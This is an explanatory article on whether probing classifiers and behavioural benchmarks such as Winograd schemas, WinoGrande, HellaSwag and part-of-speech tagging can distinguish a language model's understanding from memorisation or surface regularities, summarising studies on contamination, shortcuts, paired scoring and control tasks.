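# Whether probing classifiers can tell what a neural network understands from what it has memorised

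## What a probe measures, and what understanding and memorising mean here

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal activity, while the network stays fixed. The property may be the grammatical role of a word, the position of a piece on a game board or the truth of a sentence. If the probe predicts the property on examples it was not trained on, researchers call the property decodable and take this as evidence that the network has information about it. Probing spread in the second half of the 2010s as a way to study networks whose inner workings nobody could read directly. Researchers now regularly use it in the dispute over whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots, understand the text they process or have memorised enough of it to appear to.

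Answers alone rarely settle that dispute. The computer scientist Levesque (2014) observed in *On Our Best Behaviour* that "cheap tricks" can produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour, and argued that AI research should examine what the behaviour depends on. A New Yorker article on his work, *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?*, gives an example of a question nobody has heard before: can an alligator run the hundred-metre hurdles? Any adult can work out that it cannot, but Google at the time returned pages about Florida Gators track and field. A language model today will very likely answer no, and it could reach that answer in three different ways.

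### Three explanations of a right answer

Memorisation means producing an answer because that item, or a near copy, was in the training data. It could explain a model's answer to the alligator question, since the magazine printed the answer right after the question, and training data drawn from large parts of the web may include that page or a text that repeats it. When test items appear in training data, researchers call it contamination.

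A model could also rely on a surface regularity, a pattern in which words are used or appear together that yields right answers on new items without representing what they describe. For example, "alligator" and "hurdles" rarely appear together in ordinary text. Suppose a model answers no whenever a question pairs an animal with something its name rarely appears alongside. It will be right about alligators and hurdles, giraffes and bicycles, and many pairs that no one ever wrote down. But it will be wrong about whether a hedgehog would fit into a saxophone case, because the answer is yes even though those words appear together just as rarely.

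The model could instead represent the situation, in which an animal with a low body and short legs faces a row of barriers that a runner has to clear. This representation would apply to more cases than the word pattern. With it, the model should also answer correctly when someone lays the hurdles flat on the track or asks what would stop the animal. Knowing which words tend to appear together helps little in either case.

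Asking whether a model has understood or memorised something leaves out a third possibility, that it has learned a surface regularity. The standard check for memorisation is to test the model on new items, and a model that relies on a surface regularity also passes. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this check where it works well, on artificial languages with known grammars. The study treats memorisation as a matter of particular training strings and measures learning by how well a model generates unseen strings of the same language. These strings don't refer to anything, so a model that has learned the grammar has learned everything there is to learn. A question about alligators, by contrast, concerns animals and barriers as well as words, and success on unseen questions doesn't show which of these the model has learned about.

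The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic in the 1900s. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recounts that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the right answer. Hans did not need to memorise sums, because the cues worked for new sums as well as old ones.

Language models can get far with such cues on HellaSwag, a widely used test of common sense in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short description of an everyday scene. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the description or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Some of those unchanged choices were wrong, so accuracy is a better measure of how much the cues help. With the description removed, a Qwen 2.5 model of 32 billion parameters still gave the highest probability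 to the right ending in about 62% of items, compared with 84% with the description and 25% for guessing. One cue was the wording of the endings. An early language model had written the wrong ones, and 85% of the items had wrong endings with utterly implausible wording. Another cue was length. A small Llama model scored 72% where the right ending was the longest and 59% elsewhere.

Chizhov and colleagues blame these flaws rather than contamination alone, but their experiment cannot fully separate the two. The right endings came from existing texts, many of them from WikiHow, and a model trained on those pages would favour them for that reason as well. Writing better questions has not been an easy fix either. The Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles designed to prevent such shortcuts, also failed as a test, and researchers were already questioning in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning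 Tasks* (2018) whether high scores on them showed any common sense.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced which neurons produce a language model's answers to simple sums. They found a sparse set of neurons that each implement a simple rule, for instance by activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The unordered combination of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy, and the paper concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. These rules are not quite the same as patterns in which words appear together, but they also fall between memorising and understanding, because they can work for sums that were not in the training data, yet none of them is a procedure for addition.

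### What counts as understanding

"Understanding" needs a definition that experiments can test. A workable one is that a network understands a text to the extent that it represents what the text describes, uses that representation, and can apply it to new cases and new questions.

This is close to the position of Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, who contrasts it with two other views. One treats understanding as an absolute mapping between words and meanings, often implying that humans have special access to the meanings. The other treats it as reliability, so an enormous look-up table with a sensible reply to every input would count as understanding. Moore holds that an agent understands when a stimulus produces in it an internal representation similar enough to the intended one, so a person who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood. He counts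 reliable behaviour as necessary and the representation as sufficient. He also grants that human representations are difficult to measure, which is why the working sense is defined by use and transfer, which experiments can test, rather than by likeness to a human mind.

Some philosophers and linguists set a stricter standard for understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, because meaning requires contact with something outside the text. Others hold that understanding requires conscious experience. A probe measures numbers inside a network, so someone who holds either view can accept every probing result and still decline to say that the network understands.

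### Layers and representations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A language model first splits a text into words or pieces of words and assigns each a list of numbers. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes in information from the surrounding words, and passes new lists upward. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next word. The numbers are called activations, and the list that a layer computes for a word, a sentence or an image is called a representation. In a large model, one list may hold thousands of numbers. Nobody decides in advance what each number means. Training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, so the lists hold whatever information helps it predict.

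Different layers make different information easy for a probe to read. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that lower layers of language models are better for predicting word-level syntax, and higher layers for sentence-level syntax and semantic knowledge. Researchers therefore typically place a separate probe after each layer, as *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, explains.

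### The probing procedure

A probing experiment runs as follows.

1. Choose a property with a fixed set of values, say "can jump" and "cannot jump" for the animal in a sentence.
2. Collect sentences and label each with its value.
3. Run the sentences through the network, without changing it, and record the activations at one layer.
4. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, using part of the collection.
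5. Test the classifier on the rest.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats the network as a function f, with f_l(x) as its representation of an input x at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property. The probe's score depends on f, g, the dataset used to train the network, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. Any of the four could contribute to a high score.

The most common probe is linear, which means that it only takes weighted sums of the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

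softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b adds a constant to each label's score. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Training picks the W and b that give the correct labels the highest probability overall.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and every sentence followed the pattern "The horse came to the fence". Suppose also that training the probe on four animals gave weights (1, −1) and constant −1 for "can jump", and weights (−1, 1) and constant 1 for "cannot jump". These numbers are invented.

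| Animal | Used for | Activations | Label | Probability of "can jump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | training | (3, 1) | can | 0.88 |
| kangaroo | training | (5, 3) | can | 0.88 |
| alligator | training | (1, 1) | cannot | 0.12 |
| tortoise | training | (4, 4) | cannot | 0.12 |
| deer | test | (5, 2) | can | 0.98 |
| elephant | test | (3, 2.5) | cannot | 0.27 |

For the deer, the score for "can jump" is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 and the score for "cannot jump" is −5 + 2 + 1 = −2, so the probability of "can jump" is e² / (e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.98. The difference between the two activations separates the animals that can jump from those that cannot. Neither activation is enough alone, because the tortoise's first activation lies between those of the horse and the kangaroo, and the alligator's second activation equals the horse's. The probe classifies both test animals correctly, so the property is decodable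 from this layer, as far as two test cases can show.

What such a probe measures is how easily a weighted sum can pick out the property, and this is not the same as how much information is present. Alain and Bengio make the point with a theorem, the data processing inequality. Where Z depends on X only through Y,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A later layer can therefore never hold more information about the input than an earlier one. Yet in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, their probes did better the deeper they went. The error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Their illustration is a photograph of a lion beside the same kind of data printed as raw computer code. The code has more information in it, but only the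 photograph would warn anyone in time.

### From thermometers to doubts

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting it. Language researchers had arrived at the idea separately. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on static word embeddings. These embeddings give each word one list of numbers, computed from the words it occurs with, and the list is the same in every sentence. Between 2016 and 2018, groups led by Allyson Ettinger, Yossi Adi and Alexis Conneau probed for simple properties such as tense in sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as a single list.

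These groups drew generous conclusions from their probes. Conneau and colleagues took a probe's success to mean that the network was "storing readable tense information", and Adi and colleagues took failure to mean that a property was absent, or at least not present in a useful form. Belinkov collected the objections that followed and concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that better controls allow relative claims about how easily a probe can extract a property. The older interpretation persists. The 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI* still presents probing as a way to learn what hidden representations encode, before it notes the concerns about faithfulness that John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised in 2019.

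### Four assumptions between accuracy and understanding

Anyone who argues from a probe's accuracy to understanding, in the working sense, has to assume four things:

1. The information comes from the network and not from the probe.
2. It is more than a surface regularity.
3. The network uses it.
4. It holds beyond the cases tested.

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy can come from what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the network's random layers. Seen alone, the 98% accuracy would have suggested that the network had learned about digits. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with a baseline, the score the same probe gets from a simpler source of information, such as a random network. A probe with enough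 activations as input can also memorise its training labels, and Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, with randomly assigned labels, to detect this.

Information that does come from the network may still be shallow. The difference that separated the horse from the tortoise might track the ability to jump, or it might track how often an animal's name appears near "leap" and "gallop" in the training text. The probe would be equally accurate either way. Static word embeddings are a useful baseline because they encode only which words tend to appear near each other. If the same probe does as well on them, we don't need to suppose that the network represented a fence or an animal in front of it. Doing better on the network than on the embeddings is only limited evidence that it did, because a network can also learn patterns across whole sentences that static embeddings don't contain.

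A good probe score does not show that the network uses the information, though Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed it did. The network is trained on one task and the probe is trained afterwards on another, so the score shows only a correlation. Belinkov and two colleagues trained networks on data in which a property had the same value throughout and so could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Evidence of use requires an intervention, which means changing a representation while the network runs to see whether its output changes as predicted. If shifting the deer's activations towards the tortoise's made a model continue the story with the animal stuck at the fence, that would be evidence that the model uses the information in those activations.

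Finally, a probe's test items usually come from the same collection as its training items and share its quirks. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) measures how much worse probes do on new collections. Its probes predict language learners' proficiency from a model's representations of their writing, and the score measures agreement, with 1 for perfect and 0 for chance. The probes averaged 0.587 on new texts from the collections used in training and 0.379 on other collections, where their lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned features that accompany proficiency, such as a text's language and topic. These are again surface regularities, this time in the probe's own training data, and the model may still represent proficiency in some form that these probes missed. The jumping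 probe would need a similar test, on stories and questions in which the animal never comes to a fence.

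## Winograd schemas: why correct answers did not settle the question

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a test in which a computer program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Levesque proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. He wanted questions that people find easy, that anyone can mark, and that a program cannot answer with simple tricks. Within a decade, language models were answering about nine in ten correctly. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, later concluded that this success did not show that the models had common sense.

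### What makes a schema valid

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair comes from Levesque's first paper on the challenge:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Such pairs are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar one about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared or advocated violence.

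Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions for a valid schema.

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. A natural reading gives the pronoun a different referent in each sentence.
4. The nouns' meanings alone don't rule out one answer. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were carcinogenic fails, because women cannot be carcinogenic.
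5. Words that often appear together don't give the answer away. A sentence about a racecar that zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader wouldn't notice the ambiguity.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "suitcase" to both trophy sentences, so it has a 50% chance of being right. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes. To do better than chance, a program has to use that word, and the designers expected this to require knowledge. Here it would need to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container too small.

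Valid schemas were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour and discarded many promising sentences. One began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and then called some of "them" either foolish or worthless. He rejected it because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The standard collection has only 273 sentences. Condition 5 was also hard to check, since whether the answer can be guessed from which words often occur together depends on which texts one counts.

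### From chance to 90%

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at an AI conference in 2016. The best of the six systems entered scored 58% in the qualifying round, which used 60 simpler pronoun problems, most of them adapted from existing texts and without twins. In 2018, systems based on BERT, an early language model, did no better on a version of the schemas than a program that always gives the most frequent answer.

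In May 2019, Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences. That November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with a language model they had trained further on WinoGrande, their own large collection of similar problems. People score around 95%.

In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the Winograd Schema Challenge would lead engineers to clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues accept that he was right. They now think it was a mistake to assume that a program must resolve pronouns as people do, by drawing on knowledge of the situation. Common sense should also be useful for more than pronouns. If a trophy is too big for a suitcase, a larger trophy will be too big as well, and the same knowledge helps in judging whether a quart of milk will fit in a bottle or how a robot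 should load containers. A model can resolve the pronoun and still be unable to use this knowledge elsewhere. Kocijan and colleagues add that models that answered correctly often could not pick the right explanation.

This objection fits the working sense of understanding, which requires that a representation carry over to new questions. Kocijan and colleagues cite failures by systems from around 2020. Newer models do much better on many tasks, but the argument about what the test can show doesn't depend on those failures.

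### Leaked sentences and word associations

Levesque and his co-authors called the schemas "Google-proof" because they assumed nobody had posted the answers on the web. But the collection went online in the early 2010s. According to earlier counts cited in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), 58.2% of the schemas appear in RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models, and about 30% appear in The Pile, another such collection.

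Those counts don't measure how many answers a model has memorised. A sentence about a trophy that is too large doesn't state what "it" refers to, so a model that has seen only the sentence must still work out the answer. The answer leaks when a page also states or discusses it, as many articles do for the trophy pair. Leaks also affect newer tests and models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) audited six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Reddy checked 513 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated.

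Some of the sentences can also be answered from word associations. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke condition 5. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so a program can answer from which words usually occur together, without working out what was damaged. In another, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". A Google search in 2021 reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for the same phrase with "new".

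These 37 sentences cannot explain a score of 90%, because a program that got all of them right by association and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the language model RoBERTa-large after it had been trained on WinoGrande. It scored 89.5% on the sentences without such associations and 89.7% on the full set. If surface regularities explain its success, they must be harder to spot than associations like the one between roofs and repairs.

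### Marking the twins together

The usual way of scoring gives a point for every correct sentence, so a program that ignores the changed word still gets half the points. Elazar and colleagues proposed to give a point for a pair only if both sentences are right. In their notation, where f is the score for one sentence and x_ij is sentence j of pair i,

groupScore(x_i) = min_j f(x_ij)

so each pair gets the score of its worse half. Guessing now earns 25% instead of 50%. RoBERTa-large fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

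The two percentages correspond to 244 of 272 sentences and 108 of 136 pairs. The 108 solved pairs account for 216 of the correct sentences, which leaves 28 across the 28 failed pairs. Since a failed pair can contain at most one correct sentence, the model got exactly one right in each. So on about a fifth of the schemas, it chose the same noun even when the key word changed, and the usual scoring gave it half credit. But it still solved 79% of the pairs, far above chance, so lax scoring explains only part of its success.

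Elazar and colleagues then made the sentences nonsensical. In one version they removed both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It scored 60.7% on the first version and 64.9% on the second, where chance is 50%, so some of the original schemas contain cues that have nothing to do with the situation. On WinoGrande it scored about 53% in both versions, which suggests that WinoGrande has fewer such cues.

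RoBERTa-large had been trained on about 40,000 WinoGrande problems and could have learned much of what it needed from them. In a third experiment, Elazar and colleagues tested what language models had learned before any such training. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and had the models choose the key word. In the trophy example, the models had to choose whether "the trophy is too" should continue with "large" or "small". When the researchers scored the sentences in pairs, the models they tested performed at chance. They concluded that most of the progress came from training on the task.

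That conclusion may not extend to later models. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the experiments did not cover systems that succeed without special training. Meta's Llama 2 70B is one such system. Gevers and colleagues tested it without further training, and it scored 88% on a sample of 100 original schema sentences. Practice on the task is unlikely to explain that score, though schema sentences leaked into its training data might.

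### Shortcuts in other commonsense tests

Similar problems affect tests that don't involve pronouns. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) studied four datasets. PIQA gives a practical goal, such as filtering water on a camping trip, and two possible ways to achieve it. ARC contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains general questions with five options. ARCT presents a claim and a reason for it, and the model picks the unstated assumption that connects them.

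The researchers trained models on incomplete questions and compared the results with those for complete ones. They also ran a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the model changes its answer, and they searched the models' training texts for test items. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-large. "Part missing" means that the input left out the question or goal, or in ARCT the reason.

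| Dataset | Chance | Complete | Part missing | Share of score lost to word swaps | Items overlapping with training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 43% | 0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 62% | 13.2% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% | 64% | 1.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% | 27% | 5.1% |

On PIQA, the model could usually pick the right solution without being given the problem. Similarly, models often chose the right ending on HellaSwag without being given the start of the story. But on CommonsenseQA, the model did hardly better than guessing when the question was missing.

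Contamination is a poor explanation for these results. ARCT had no overlap with the training texts, yet the model did nearly as well when it wasn't given the reason. On PIQA, the model scored 83.5% on overlapping items and 78.9% on the rest, so leaks raised its overall score by less than one point.

The word swaps are less conclusive. On one ARC question, replacing "ability" with "capacity" in a wrong option made the model choose it. A person would hardly notice that change, but programs that swap words can also make sentences ungrammatical or alter their meaning, so some of the drop in scores may come from damaged questions. Branco and colleagues also did not identify the shortcuts. They looked for single words that give answers away and found none common enough to explain the scores.

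### WinoGrande and WinoWhat

Sakaguchi and colleagues designed WinoGrande to avoid the weaknesses of the original schemas. Crowdworkers instructed to avoid word associations wrote about 44,000 problems, and an algorithm filtered out items with patterns that a machine could exploit. A blank replaces the pronoun in each item. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) reprints one in which Ian, who has already had a bowl, volunteers to eat Dennis's menudo, a tripe soup, "because _ despised eating intestine". The answer is Dennis.

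When WinoGrande appeared, people scored 94% on it and the best model scored 79.1%. OpenAI later reported 87.5% for GPT-4. But many WinoGrande items don't meet Levesque's conditions for a Winograd schema, and some have no twin, a nearly identical sentence with the opposite answer. Gevers and colleagues tested whether models would score as well when the same problems were reworded.

Researchers paraphrased the 1,267 items in WinoGrande's validation set so that the blank came at the end. This set has public answers and is the part of WinoGrande that studies usually report on. Five language models proposed paraphrases, and the researchers chose the best for each item, corrected 433 by hand and dropped 82 items that were ungrammatical or broke the rules for schemas. They then tested ten models from the Llama 2, Google Gemma 2 and older Meta OPT families. In the table, the first two columns of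 figures show accuracy on WinoGrande before and after paraphrasing, and the last two show the same for the sample of 100 original Winograd sentences.

| Model | WinoGrande | Paraphrased | Winograd sample | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 62% | 83% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 59% | 83% | 64% |
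| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% | 76% | 51% |
| OPT 1.3B | 60% | 53% | 72% | 54% |
| OPT 6.7B | 66% | 54% | 82% | 56% |
| OPT 13B | 65% | 56% | 81% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |

Every model scored 6 to 12 points lower on the paraphrased WinoGrande items, and several came close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gevers and colleagues also sorted the items by whether they require physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal knowledge. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 lost accuracy in all five categories. The smallest OPT model improved slightly on spatial and temporal items, but its accuracy on the original versions had been close to chance.

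Memorisation explains little of the drop on WinoGrande. Researchers can search the training data of two other model families, Pythia and the first Llama. Pythia's data, The Pile, contained none of the validation items, yet the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%. The first Llama's data contained 22 of them, mostly because academic papers had quoted them as examples. Gevers and colleagues found no significant difference between the models' scores on those 22 items and on the rest. With so few items, the test could easily have missed a difference, but even if the leak had turned wrong answers into right ones on all 22, it would have raised the score by less than two points, while the Llama models lost 10 to 12.

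On the Winograd sample, where leaks were far more common, the drop was 18 to 32 points. One would expect this if models had memorised some of those sentences, though the sample is small. The search also covered only complete copies in the first stage of training, so it would have missed reworded items and any that developers used in later stages.

The cause of the WinoGrande drop is uncertain because the scoring method changed along with the wording. In the original format, the researchers put each name in the blank and compared how probable the model found the rest of the sentence. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the names themselves. If a is the name, the two methods choose the a that gives the higher value of

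WinoGrande: log P(text after the blank | text before the blank, a)

WinoWhat: log P(a | text before the blank)

For the menudo item, the first method compares how well "despised eating intestine" follows "Ian" and "Dennis". An invented paraphrase might end "the one who despised eating intestine was _", and the second method would then compare "Ian" with "Dennis" directly. Gevers and colleagues consider the second method better, because a phrase can follow a name naturally for reasons unrelated to who the blank refers to. They suggest that the change in scoring could explain the drop. The second method may also be biased, since a model may assign a higher probability to a common name than to a rare one whatever the sentence says. The first method limits this effect because both names precede the same words.

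The paraphrases could also be at fault. Three annotators checked 100 of them and unanimously accepted only 85. An experiment that reworded the sentences but kept the blank in the middle could use the old scoring throughout, and would show how much the wording matters. Even without that experiment, WinoWhat shows that WinoGrande scores depend heavily on how the question is posed, which is a reason not to treat them as a measure of common sense.

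*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, examined whether such revisions make better tests. It compared 23 models on four commonsense tests, a revised version of each, and eight tasks that require common sense in context, such as working out what a character falsely believes. Only WinoWhat substantially changed how the models ranked, and none of the revisions made the tests substantially better at predicting performance on the eight tasks. Both versions predicted some tasks, notably the one on false beliefs, beyond what a model's size and general ability would predict, and others hardly at all. The 23 models come from open families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so these results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

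### Why answers fit more than one process

All of these studies face the same difficulty, because different internal processes can give the same answers. A program could follow a single rule: in any sentence of the form "A doesn't fit in B because it's too", choose A if the next word is "large" and B if it is "small". The rule solves both trophy sentences, and it also works for nouns that nobody has put together before, such as a piano and a lift. The program would pass a check for memorisation and earn full marks under paired scoring, even though nothing in it represents the size of any object.

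A test shows what a program does with a fixed set of questions, and any process that answers them all correctly passes. Twin sentences rule out processes that ignore the key word, and paraphrases rule out some that depend on exact phrasing, but more than one process could still give the correct answers.

Someone who favours behavioural tests can reply that better questions will narrow that set far enough. If the rule above ignores the word "around", it fails on "The belt doesn't fit around the tree because it's too large", where "it" is the tree. A programmer could add a line for belts and trees, but the next question might be about lids and jars, or about what would happen if the tree were thinner. A process that represents sizes can handle all of these without a new line for each. We also judge other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Kocijan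 and colleagues recommend more demanding tests of this kind, such as free-form questions about a long document or interactive questioning.

The reply is a good one, and two studies from 2025 show how far it applies. *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoCo, a benchmark that tests whether a model's correct answers agree with one another. One item asks what a person wants to do after feeling the effect of playing a football game. The answer, to rest, depends on two facts, that playing football makes people tired and that tired people want to rest. CoCo also tests each fact separately. A model that combines facts to reach its answers should know the facts behind its correct answers.

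GPT-4o answered 65.2% of these combined questions correctly, but it also got all the single facts right in only 49.7% of those cases. People answered 87.8% correctly and got all the single facts right in 90.3% of those cases. Knowing the facts helped GPT-4o on two-step chains like the football question, where it was right 53.9% of the time when it knew both. But the published figures imply that it was still right about 36% of the time when it missed at least one, compared with 20% for guessing among five options.

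An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden this, so the behavioural approach is informative, but it doesn't show how the model reached those answers. Li and colleagues checked some of the cases by hand and found that models sometimes used other facts, which is legitimate reasoning. A model might also eliminate the implausible options. CoCo counts a fact as known when the model correctly answers a multiple-choice question about it, so the original doubt applies to each fact too, because a word association could also produce that answer.

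Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B write several solutions to each question and kept the correct one that used the fewest pieces of knowledge. They measured difficulty by how many of those pieces the question did not already supply. When the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, it scored 84.1% on the easiest third of CommonsenseQA questions and 59.3% on the hardest third. This gap, which a single average would conceal, suggests that many questions that look like simple recall require several steps.

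The study also gave models the needed knowledge along with each question, to see whether they failed for lack of facts. But that knowledge can contain the answer. For example, the correct answer to where all animals live is the surface of the Earth, and one of the extracted facts is that the surface of the Earth is a universal habitat, so a model could answer correctly by matching words. The difficulty measure has a similar weakness. It counts the steps in a written solution, but the models scored 84.1% and 59.3% without writing one, so we can only guess what steps they took internally.

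Behavioural tests can rule out particular explanations for a model's correct answers, and a model that passes many varied tests deserves more credit than one that passes only a pronoun test. But each test rules out only the shortcuts that would produce different answers to its questions. Explanations that predict the same answers may still differ in what the network computes, such as whether it represents the size of the trophy. Researchers can look for such representations with a probe, as they have for the plausibility of events.

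## Part-of-speech tags: how much the classifier learns by itself

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. It was a common task in early probing work, and probes on the best networks of the time scored about 97%. It was also the first task where researchers seriously doubted such scores, because with enough labelled examples, a probe can learn to tag words with little help from the network it is supposed to examine.

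Tagging tests whether a network takes context into account only when a word is ambiguous. "Blind", for example, is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". A probe receives the activations for one word at a time, so it can tag "blind" correctly in both sentences only if those activations carry information about the neighbouring words. Most words are less ambiguous than this. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) ignored the sentence and gave each word its most common tag in the training data. This was right 89.9% of the time on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection with 45 tags, so about 90 of the 97 points require no context.

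### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which kind of training teaches a network most about grammar. They trained some networks to predict words and others to translate English into German, to produce the sentence before or after a given one, or to reproduce their input. For comparison, they included an untrained network with random weights. All were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry information forward.

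The table shows tagging accuracy when the probe was trained on all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labelled sentences. Among the trained networks, the highest accuracy came from ones that predicted words.

| Labelled sentences | Word list | Untrained network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network scored more than halfway between the word list and the best trained network, although it had learned nothing about English. Random weights scramble the information in a sentence without removing it. The activations for "blind" after "can" differ consistently from those for "blind" after "is". Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples can work out which words are nearby and memorise which combinations go with which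 tags.

To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained other probes to name a word a few places away from the current one. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks were still better for tagging, so their advantage must come from something other than the identity of the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained networks had learned about grammar. The advantage is largest when labels are scarce. When the probes were trained on 1% of the sentences, the one on the trained network lost only about two points, while the one on the untrained network did worse than the word list.

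They found the same pattern on a harder task, with 1,327 tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. With all the labels, the word list scored 71.6%, the untrained network 85.4% and the best trained network 93.1%. With 1% of the labels, the scores were 62.3%, 60.9% and 83.9%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A random network shows how well a probe can do without a trained network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the trained network and gave the probe a task that the network could not have learned.

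In their control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a tag at random, drawn so that each tag is about as common as in the real data. If "blind" happens to receive "preposition", then "blind" counts as a preposition wherever it occurs. These tags have nothing to do with English, so a probe can only predict them by memorising a tag for each word. It cannot work out the tag of a word that was missing from its training data, except by luck. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

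selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a bottom layer that represents each word separately and two layers above it that take in context. They compared a linear probe with a larger probe, a neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer.

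| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A layer of ELMo has 1,024 activations, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the larger probe more than a million. The extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real tags may come from the larger probe's greater power rather than from anything in ELMo. A linear probe only partly solves this problem, since it still learned 71% of the random tags.

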